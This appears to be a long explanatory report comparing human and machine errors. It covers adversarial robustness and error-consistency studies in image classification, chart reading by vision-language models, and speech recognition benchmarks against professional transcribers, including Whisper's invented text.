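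The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning they no longer showed the labelled object clearly enough. An image counted as valid if at least one person identified it with high confidence, or if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) identified it correctly. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people after the attack.

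Adversarial changes can make some worst-case error unavoidable even when the Bayes error is zero. Suppose the permitted changes can turn a picture of a horse and a picture of a deer into the same image. Any label a classifier gives that image will be wrong for at least one of the two originals. More training data cannot help, but a tighter limit on the changes would.

Invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors under attack. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The rival explanation that faulty labels cause much of the remaining error is therefore partly right here, as it was for ImageNet. However, the network still trails people by 17 percentage points.

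The close match between the predicted limit and the estimate of human accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they did not classify the 7,371 images that the network got right. Any mistakes on those images would lower the human estimate. That estimate also depends on which network the attack targeted, whereas the predicted limit is meant to hold for very large networks that nobody has trained.

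#### The best results and what they cost

The best robust accuracy on the main public leaderboard, RobustBench, is only slightly higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' result. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these figures for the leading models:

| Test | Largest permitted change to each colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.28% |
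| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. The CIFAR-10 leader appears to be Bartoldson and colleagues' network with this step added, since the two have the same design and accuracy on unaltered images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

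Robustness claims also need independent checks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that stronger attacks reduced that defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The leaderboard networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, each at the limit in the table. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on images with other kinds of distortion. In Ford and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from about 85% to 55%.

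### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that a small change to the image can reverse these patterns. Adversarial training discourages the network from using them, which makes it more robust but less accurate on unaltered images because it loses useful information.

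"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any rule that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For a task with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and scale the feature f so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but not after these changes.

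Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to learn from by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. A person might see a clear photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

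With new classes chosen at random, the visible object gave almost no information about the label. The new network still got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every class had a fixed replacement, so that all dogs might be labelled "cats". A network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would then label real dogs "cats". Accuracy on the ordinary test images was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with fixed replacements.

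The new networks must therefore have learned faint patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. In the random version, the alterations may have left weak traces of visible features that helped the networks a little. Such traces cannot explain the fixed-replacement result, because there the visible features pointed to the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with fairly good accuracy on adversarially altered images. When they rebuilt the training images from an ordinary network's features instead, the resulting network had almost no robustness. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from patterns in the data, not from the training method alone.

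Shared patterns would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the apparently mislabelled images were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original network.

For the first claim, this result means that more data from the same source would not remove the faint patterns, just as it would not remove shortcut features. For the second claim, it is good evidence that networks can make different errors from people because they use different information. However, the experiment did not compare the networks' internal activity with people's.

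Non-robust features are only part of the explanation. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one trained network.

The division between visible and invisible patterns is also not sharp. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small fragments of patterns that people do use, while others respond to coincidental patterns in the dataset. A network that relies on the fragments therefore has more in common with human vision than its mistakes suggest.

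### Altered images that mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues review several experiments in which altered images also misled people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool ordinary networks and briefly showed the images to people. The alterations made people less accurate, but generally not when people had enough time to look. A 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues also provides evidence that subtle alterations can influence people.

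Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small alterations to high-resolution ImageNet pictures could mislead people, especially when the alterations were designed to fool an adversarially trained network. Extra viewing time did not always help. The stronger effect of these alterations would make sense if adversarial training makes networks rely more on features that people also use, since an attack would then have to change those features to fool the network.

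*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a network had given to each adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images. They could therefore see some of what caused the network's errors, but they would not necessarily have chosen the same labels themselves.

Subramanian and colleagues (2023) found that people used a narrower range of spatial frequencies than networks did to classify images. Spatial frequency describes how finely a pattern varies across an image, from broad shapes to fine texture. The human range lay inside the networks' range, so an alteration could affect detail that both used or detail that only the networks used.

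Bartoldson and colleagues' human study gives a rough idea of how the errors divide for a network with unusually good robust accuracy. The network and most of the people made the same mistake on about 280 altered images. The network made another 1,902 errors on images that still counted as recognisable, several times the number it clearly shared with people.

That comparison favours people, because researchers in all of these experiments created the images by searching for alterations that fool networks, not people. An equally thorough search against human vision might find many more alterations that mislead people, including some that would not mislead networks.

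## Tests of which images people and models get wrong

A fairer comparison uses images that nobody has tuned to fool people or networks. Researchers show the same photographs or distorted pictures to both, and record which ones each person and network gets wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors match. If a person and a network each misclassify 200 of 1,000 images, they may have missed the same 200 or two completely different sets of 200.

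### Agreement beyond chance

Two observers will share some errors by chance. Suppose each is right on 80% of 1,000 images and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 40 images. If we count them as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, they agree on 68%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring how far agreement exceeds this chance level, which they call error consistency. They calculate it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters:

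kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, 40 shared errors give an agreement of 0.68 and a kappa of 0. If the observers share 120 errors, each makes another 80 alone, and both are right on the remaining 720 images. Agreement is then 0.84, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Sharing all 200 errors gives a kappa of 1, and sharing none gives −0.25.

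Kappa ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so a person who calls a blurred cat a dog counts as agreeing with a network that calls it an oven. Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare, because a single image can move the result from "unrelated" to "fairly similar". For example, if two observers each make two errors on 100 images, kappa is −0.02 when they share neither error, 0.49 when they share one and 1 when they share both.

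Observers with very different accuracies can't reach a high kappa. If one is right on 90% of images and the other on 30%, they can agree on at most 40%. Chance alone would give 34% agreement, so kappa can't exceed about 0.09.

Wrong labels raise kappa, because two observers who both give the true answer are both marked wrong. In the early ImageNet comparison, GoogLeNet and a trained annotator shared 30 misses on 1,500 images, which gives a kappa of about 0.3. Kappa between that annotator and a second one was only about 0.2, though that figure rests on five shared misses. By this measure, the network was at least as close to the annotator as a second person was. But some of the 30 shared misses may be due to wrong labels.

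### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann wanted images on which both people and models make many mistakes, so they used distorted pictures from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and other colleagues. The pictures included 160 line drawings made by an edge-detection program, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 texture-shape conflict images, in which an algorithm had put the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as elephant skin onto a cat.

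Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers gave the same pictures to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These networks, the standard design at the time, scan an image with small pattern detectors. ImageNet's classes are narrower, such as individual dog breeds, so the team averaged each network's scores for the classes within each category to get an answer in the same 16 categories.

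They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops built to imitate the primate visual system. The table gives the average kappa on the conflict images. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and ResNet-50 is a more accurate successor.

| Pair of observers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
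| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks' errors resembled each other more than people's errors did, and hardly resembled people's. The highest kappa was 0.793, on line drawings, between two networks of different designs with 121 and 18 layers. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were closer to people on silhouettes, no closer on conflict images or line drawings, and slightly further away on ordinary photographs. The photograph comparison used only two people, and both people and networks were right about 96% of the time, so kappa is least reliable there.

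Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. On the conflict images, however, the low kappa values are largely due to the difference in accuracy. The published accuracies count the shape category as correct, which gives people an average of 78% and ResNet-50 18%. If the team scored kappa the same way, the highest possible value for an average person and ResNet-50 was about 0.12, and 0.068 is more than half of that. On line drawings, where people averaged 87% and the networks about 23%, the maximum is about 0.08.

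People and models do use different strategies on the conflict images, but this is clear from the accuracies alone, and kappa adds little. Silhouettes are a better test because the accuracies were closer and kappa could have reached 0.4 or more. They are also the images on which better networks made more human-like errors.

Random lapses also lower kappa more for people than for networks. A trained network normally gives the same answer every time it is given an image, but a person shown a picture for a fifth of a second will sometimes blink, lose attention or click the wrong button. If all errors came from such lapses, two people with identical strategies would have a kappa of 0. This may be part of why networks agree with each other more than people do. Because even two people can't reach a kappa of 1, researchers compare a model's agreement with people to the agreement between people.

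Shared errors can't prove a shared strategy either, although systems with similar strategies will make similar errors, apart from random lapses. Geirhos and colleagues compare Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that take different steps but always produce the same sorted list. An observer who sees only their outputs could not tell them apart.

### Texture and shape

The conflict images originally tested which cue an observer relies on. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. If a network names the shape on 150 of 1,000 conflict images, the texture on 550 and something else on 300, its shape bias is 150/(150 + 550), or about 21%. That is typical of an ordinary convolutional network trained on ImageNet, whereas people mostly choose the shape.

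A preference for texture makes sense for a network trained only on ImageNet. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that small local patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet images, so texture works as a shortcut. Changing the training images can remove the preference. When Geirhos's earlier team repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, a network trained on the new versions reached a shape bias of 81%.

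That network's errors on the conflict images were also more human-like. Its kappa with people was 0.195, compared with 0.068 for the ordinary version and 0.331 between two people. But a network that answers by shape also has more of its answers counted as correct on these images, which raises the highest kappa it can reach. The increase therefore doesn't show how much more closely the network and people agree about which shapes are hard to recognise.

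Tuli and colleagues found that greater shape bias doesn't always bring more human-like errors. They trained a ResNet and Vision Transformers on the same data. The transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, had a higher shape bias and a higher kappa with people. But the ResNet was closer to people when the comparison also included which wrong answer each observer gave, out of 240 possible confusions among the 16 categories.

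They then trained the ResNet further on rotated, blurred, noisy and recoloured photographs. Its shape bias rose, but its kappa with people fell. The two measures can move in opposite directions because shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, which are most of the mistakes.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest survey of shape bias, covering 52 models. Vision Transformers and adversarially trained networks had more shape bias than most convolutional networks, and shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the adversarial training. None of the models matched people. The survey predates the large vision-language models now in use.

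Stronger adversarial training also made the networks' errors more human-like. Across all the distorted images in the survey, average kappa with people rose from 0.178 without adversarial training to 0.240 with the strongest version. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, so higher accuracy can't explain the increase in kappa. The increase is consistent with experiments on altered images, which suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on features that people also use.

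### Models trained on far more data

The 2021 survey was mainly meant to test whether newer models were closing the gap. The team showed 17 sets of distorted images to 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers in total. Five sets consisted of sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, images with conflicting texture and shape, and pictures repainted in an artistic style. The other twelve contained photographs altered more mechanically, for example by blurring them, lowering the contrast, adding noise, rotating them or swapping the colours.

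The table shows some of the models, with accuracy and kappa averaged over all 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
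| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |

Accuracy improved greatly with more training data, and the best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. Errors also became more human-like on average, but this trend was less reliable. Noisy Student, which learned partly from labels another network had assigned, was by far the most accurate model but had nearly the lowest kappa in the table. BiT-M, trained on 14 million images, made more human-like errors than SWSL, trained on 940 million.

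The averages combine two different patterns. On sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, texture-shape conflicts and blurred images, more accurate models made errors more like people's, and the models trained on large collections did best. On sketches, a few of these models agreed with people more than with standard networks, which no earlier model had done. On the other twelve image sets, more accurate models did not make errors more like people's, and a large gap remained.

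The success on those five sets needs qualification because they are the ones on which people were more accurate than most models, so any improvement in a model's accuracy also raised the limit on its kappa. Familiarity may also matter, since people see drawings and silhouettes from childhood, whereas a network trained only on ImageNet sees mostly photographs. CLIP's training pictures probably included many drawings, so its gains on sketches might come from having seen more sketches, without any broader change in how it recognises objects.

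For other distortions, it is hard to say whether people or models have more relevant experience. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP's training data probably included few of their exact distortions, but more grey or low-contrast pictures than ImageNet does. Few people have much experience of photographs with scrambled spatial structure or reversed colours. When an image is unfamiliar to both people and models, their errors may partly reflect how each handles unfamiliar images.

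To find out what made CLIP more human-like, the team used it to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This model hardly differed from a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network did poorly on most of the distorted images. So neither better labels nor training on image-text pairs was enough by itself, and the explanation probably involves both the training method and the network's design.

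#### Four people and a brief glance

Each of the twelve mechanically distorted sets had only four human participants, so the human-human baseline comes from six pairs of people. The team chose to test a few people thoroughly, in a darkened room with a calibrated screen, instead of many people online. More than a thousand answers per person make each individual's results fairly precise, but four people are too few to show how much the baseline would vary across the population.

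Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned picture that interrupted further processing. This makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass, because longer viewing would let the human brain go over the image again. "Better than people" here therefore means better than people at a glance. With more time, people would probably recognise more images, and their remaining errors might be different. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about mistakes that look absurd to someone with time to study a photograph.

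### Changing the labels and the networks

Networks might resemble one another only because they learned from the same labels or share a design. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, varied both on undistorted CIFAR-10 images. Their human data were three sets of labels from online workers, each between 81.9% and 82.8% accurate. They trained networks on 40,000 of these imperfectly labelled images using 13 methods, most of them designed to cope with wrong labels. On another 10,000 images, the networks were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate, so all of them were more accurate than the workers whose labels they had learned from.

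Liu and colleagues trained each network on one of the three sets of human answers to vary the labels. They then measured how often two observers, human or network, matched on a sample balanced between right and wrong answers, where unrelated errors would give about 50%. Networks matched each other on at least 59% of images, even when trained on different people's labels, but matched people on only 46% to 49%. The results were similar when the team randomly assigned three different network designs.

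The labels therefore don't explain the resemblance, but the photographs might, because every network learned from the same ones. The 2021 survey by Geirhos and colleagues supports this explanation. On line drawings, two different designs trained on ImageNet had a kappa of 0.68, while two networks of the same design had a kappa of only 0.10 when one had learned from the repainted version. The figures were 0.74 and 0.44 on sketches, but nearly equal on silhouettes, at 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcut features.

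#### Hard for whom?

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the same images are difficult for people and networks. Networks were much less accurate on images where other networks failed or where their own confidence was low, but people's accuracy hardly depended on either. Both people and networks made more errors on images that people took a long time to label or disagreed about.

Images that are hard for people tend to be hard for networks too, but networks also make errors on images that people find easy, as is commonly observed. Some of the shared difficulty probably comes from CIFAR-10 pictures that are too small to contain enough detail for anyone.

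#### Combining a person with a network

Different errors are useful if one observer can correct the other. Liu and colleagues calculated how accurate a pair would be if someone who knew the truth always picked the better of its two answers. A network trained in the ordinary way was 85.0% accurate alone. It could reach 95.8% when paired with a set of human labels that was 81.9% accurate, but only 92.3% when paired with the best available second network, which was 90.0% accurate. The human labels helped more, despite being less accurate, because they were wrong on different images than the first network.

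We can also calculate kappa from these accuracies. The network and the people were both wrong on about 4.2% of images, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were unrelated, so their kappa is about 0.11. The two networks were both wrong on 7.7%, and their kappa is about 0.56. The second network was the partner that added most to the first one's accuracy, so the errors of other pairs of networks probably overlapped even more.

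In practice, nobody knows which answer is right, so the team tried using the human answer whenever the network's confidence fell below a threshold. This raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points using the best partner network's answers instead. Using a majority vote of the three human labels raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

The size of these gains depends on the people who labeled the images. A worker who mislabels nearly one image in five may be hurrying or clicking carelessly. Careless errors are unrelated to anything a network does, so they would lower the measured resemblance between people and networks. But they can't explain why people did so well on the images that networks found hard. Each set of labels also probably came from many workers, so none of the three "humans" necessarily behaves like a single person.

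### Grading distortions by human difficulty

If people find a blurred image much harder than a noisy one, comparing blur with noise mixes the type of distortion with its difficulty. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used the human answers from the 2021 survey to regrade 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much each reduced human accuracy.

Their score starts from the log-odds of a participant's accuracy a, which is ln(a/(1 − a)). This spreads out accuracies that would otherwise bunch together near 100%. The score is then:

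difficulty score = (average log-odds on distorted images − average on undistorted images) / spread on undistorted images

The spread is the standard deviation across participants, which was 0.28 on undistorted images. The log-odds on those images averaged 2.14, equivalent to about 89% accuracy. If a distortion reduced every participant's accuracy to 60%, the log-odds would be 0.41 and the score would be (0.41 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −6.2.

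Xu and colleagues used a clustering method to sort the conditions into four groups: almost undistorted, moderately hard, very hard, and so distorted that people could only guess. They left the last group out of their ranking of models because errors on unrecognisable images reveal little about strategy. Difficulty was a better predictor of which mistakes people made than distortion type. Human errors on two different distortions of moderate difficulty were often more alike than errors on mild and severe versions of the same distortion.

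The team tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP. They measured error consistency and also whether two observers who both got an image wrong chose the same wrong answer, again corrected for chance. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people, so a score of 1 would mean that a model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

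On moderately hard images, vision-language models and convolutional networks made errors more like people's than transformers did. On very hard images, vision-language models and transformers were closer to people than convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. Averaging over all distortion strengths would hide this reversal between transformers and convolutional networks. Vision-language models came closest to people overall, but no model was nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other.

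Xu and colleagues describe that baseline as an upper limit, but a model could in principle exceed it. Each person's answers include random slips that no one else can predict, so a model that captured only what people have in common, with no slips of its own, should agree with each person more closely than another person does. Falling short of the baseline is therefore stronger evidence that a model differs from people than falling short of a true ceiling would be.

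The advantage of vision-language models is harder to explain. CLIP and BLIP learned from far more images than most of the other models, which were trained only on ImageNet, so the amount and variety of their training data may matter as much as the text. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which is convolutional, so the groups don't fully separate the architectures. Regrading the images makes the comparison fairer, but the rankings still rely on human data from the 2021 survey, in which four participants per condition saw images for 200 milliseconds.

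The second measure sometimes gave a different result. When the contrast was very low, people largely found the same images hard but gave different wrong answers, as we would expect if they were guessing. On moderately hard images, people often chose the same wrong answer, and so did some of the models. Human and model errors are therefore similar partly because of the images themselves, which can look like the same wrong object to very different observers.

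### Reading charts

Researchers have also tested whether people and vision-language models differ at reading charts, which requires reasoning as well as recognition. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared people with eight models on 851 questions from six tests. Some questions required reading a value from a bar chart, while others required arithmetic or a conclusion about a trend.

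For each question, the team recorded the share of people who answered correctly and the share of a model's repeated answers that were correct, then correlated the two across questions. To estimate how high this correlation could realistically be, they split the human participants into halves and correlated the halves' results, adjusting for the smaller groups. This benchmark serves a similar purpose to the human-human baseline but uses averages over many people.

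Questions that were hard for people were somewhat harder for the models, but every model's pattern of errors differed reliably from the human one, and none came near the benchmark. Verma and colleagues also found that the similarity depended on the level of detail. Across six combinations of task and answer format, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with that of GPT-4V, the best model. Across types of chart, the correlation was only 0.40 and not statistically significant. A model can therefore do badly on the same broad kinds of task as people but fail on different charts.

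Some errors had little to do with reading charts. Depending on the model, 32% to 83% of answers were in a usable form, such as a single number or one of the listed options. Counting the rest as wrong adds mistakes that people would rarely make, so the team ran the analysis both with and without those answers. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and current models read charts much better, so these results can't show whether today's remaining errors are any closer to human ones.

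## Speech recognisers compared with professional transcribers

Speech is a useful check on the findings from images because professional transcribers can replay a recording as often as they like, whereas the volunteers in the image experiments saw each picture for a fifth of a second. But the size of the gap between people and machines depends heavily on how carefully the transcribers work and how researchers count mistakes.

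### Word error rate

Speech researchers usually count errors by the word. A program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a reference transcript in whichever way needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and extra words (insertions, I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference, N:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

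Suppose someone said "she put the red cup on the table" and the recogniser wrote "she just put the red cap on table". It inserted "just", replaced "cup" with "cap" and left out the second "the". That is three errors in eight words, an error rate of 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words.

The scoring program also counts harmless differences, so a recogniser that writes "going to" where the reference has "gonna" is charged with two errors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, found that standardising spelling and format before scoring cut the error rate by up to half on several tests. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* describes a check of 200 utterances on which Whisper and a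 human transcriber differed. In 66 of them, Whisper's version was still accurate enough for many purposes. Part of the measured error therefore comes from the reference transcripts, just as part of the measured error on ImageNet comes from its labels.

### How IBM's transcribers changed the verdict

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that a Microsoft recogniser had matched professional transcribers on telephone calls. The test used calls from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

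To measure human error, the team added the recordings to the weekly workload of Microsoft's usual transcription contractor, without comment. One person transcribed each short segment and a second corrected the transcript.

These human error rates seemed high to Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM, who repeated the measurement more carefully in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers with good records studied the conventions behind the reference transcripts and listened to the audio several times, and a fourth then checked their work.

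| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contractor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The machine's narrow win on CallHome becomes a clear loss with IBM's figures. Even the least accurate of IBM's three transcribers had an error rate of 8.7% before checking, well below both recognisers' rates. On Switchboard, the same person's unchecked rate was 6.1%, slightly above both recognisers' rates, so the machines were within the range of professional work.

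*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) suggests that the CallHome figures differ so much because IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's contractor heard isolated segments, as the recogniser did. Hearing the whole conversation helps with unfamiliar words and ways of speaking. Much of the gap consists of missing words. The contractor left out "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

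Both measurements also favoured people in some ways. IBM reported the score of the transcriber who did best on the test itself, and Microsoft's team adjusted the format of the human transcripts by trial and error to match the reference. Microsoft's figure is a fair estimate of what a paying customer would get, while IBM's is closer to what people can achieve.

In 2015, "Deep Speech 2" reported that its recogniser had an error rate of 5.3% on clear audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection, against 5.8% for people. Its developers suspected there was little room for improvement, but Radford and colleagues report that the best error rate on that test has since fallen to 1.4%. An error curve that levels off near the human rate may therefore still be well above the Bayes error, the lowest rate any system could achieve.

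### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on Microsoft's recogniser, compared its mistakes with the contractor's. They calculated human and machine error rates for each speaker and found a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Two CallHome speakers had very high machine error rates because they shared a telephone line with someone who talked more, and the recogniser treated each line as one speaker. Without those two, the CallHome correlation was 0.80.

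IBM's team suspected that the recognisers benefited from familiar voices, because 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training data. The machine made more errors on the four new speakers (7.5% compared with 5.9%). But the human contractor, who had not trained on the familiar voices, showed nearly the same difference (7.7% compared with 6.0%). The new speakers were probably harder to understand, although four people are too few to rule out some benefit from familiarity.

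The most common mistakes were also similar. Both people and the machine wrote "is" for "was" and "the" for "a", and both often left out "I", "it" and "and". The main exception was that the machine more often mistook hesitations such as "uh" for acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". It did so 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, compared with five and four times for the contractor. Stolcke and Droppo note that the sounds have opposite functions. Speakers use "uh" to get the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to invite them to continue, so people have good reason to notice the difference.

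Finally, they tested whether people could tell the human transcripts from the machine ones. Visitors to a speech-processing conference saw the correct text of an utterance beside the human and machine transcripts, at least one of which contained an error, and tried to pick the human one without hearing the recording. They succeeded in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing.

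These results are evidence against the idea that machine errors are always unlike human ones, but some are stronger than others. A correlation between speakers shows that fast talkers or bad phone lines cause trouble for both recognisers and transcribers, but the two could still miss different words. Overlap in very common words is weak evidence because those words would top almost any list of errors. The guessing game is better evidence because it included rare mistakes too. Even so, two transcripts can look equally human while containing errors in different places, and Stolcke and Droppo did not calculate error consistency word by word. The calls also closely resembled the recogniser's training data.

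### How many hours of speech?

*A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) estimated how much training data a recogniser would need to match a human listener. It used published error rates on broadcast news from systems trained on up to 140 hours of speech. Error fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in training hours. If that trend continued, error would reach nearly zero at 600,000 to 800,000 hours for one set of systems and 3 million to 10 million hours for another.

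Moore roughly estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. He calculated that a recogniser trained on 10,000 hours would still have an error rate of 10% to 20%. He concluded that more data alone would not be a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour of speech.

Whisper tests this forecast at close to the scale that Moore had in mind. Its developers collected 680,000 hours of audio with matching text from the internet, including about 438,000 hours of English transcription. They also trained a medium-sized version on random subsets:

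| Hours of training audio, all languages and tasks | Average error on 12 English tests | Average error on a multilingual test |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

If we treat each increase in training data as following a power law with no floor, the exponent for English drops from about 0.64 over the first doubling to 0.04 over the final 12.5-fold increase. The multilingual exponent drops later and less far, from about 0.35 to 0.09. In Google's image-text experiments, performance on common inputs likewise stopped improving before performance on rare ones.

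Radford and colleagues offer two explanations for the levelling off. The network may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to use all the data. Alternatively, speech recognition may be approaching the limit of what more data can do. Every run in the table used the same size of network, so the results can't distinguish these explanations. Larger versions of Whisper also brought diminishing returns in English, which the team thinks may be a sign that the model is nearing human performance.

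Whisper's developers compared it with people by sending 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to five professional transcription services. The best service, whose transcribers had computer assistance, had an error rate 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's. The four purely human services beat it by only a fraction of a point. With 25 recordings, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

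Moore was therefore too pessimistic about human-level accuracy. Microsoft's 2016 recogniser had already reached a 5.8% error rate on telephone conversations, which are harder than broadcast news, using about 2,000 hours of recorded calls. Much of the improvement came from neural networks, the sort of change in method he had asked for. His straight-line extrapolations were also bound to fail eventually, because they lead to error rates below zero.

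But Moore was roughly right that machines would need 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a 2024 article from the University of Zurich, reports that a later version, Whisper large-v3, was trained on over 500 years of nonstop speech. That is about 4.4 million hours, or 440 times what Moore's ten-year-old has heard.

### Text that nobody spoke

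Larger versions of Whisper confused similar-sounding words less often. Radford and colleagues describe many of the remaining errors as "decidedly non-human". Whisper sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, dropped the first or last words of a segment, or wrote text unrelated to the recording.

The likely cause is how it generates text. One part of the network turns up to 30 seconds of sound into an internal representation. Another part, the decoder, produces the transcript one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the sound and the text so far. The decoder is in effect a language model, so it can continue fluently even when the sound provides little information. Microsoft's earlier system instead ranked up to 500 candidate transcripts that its sound models had helped to select, which probably kept its transcripts closer to the recording.

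*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that invented text was more common in Whisper's transcripts of people whose recordings contained longer stretches without speech, a common symptom of the language disorder aphasia. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, other widely used recognisers did not share this tendency. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker describes a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper adds text about a "terror knife" and people being killed.

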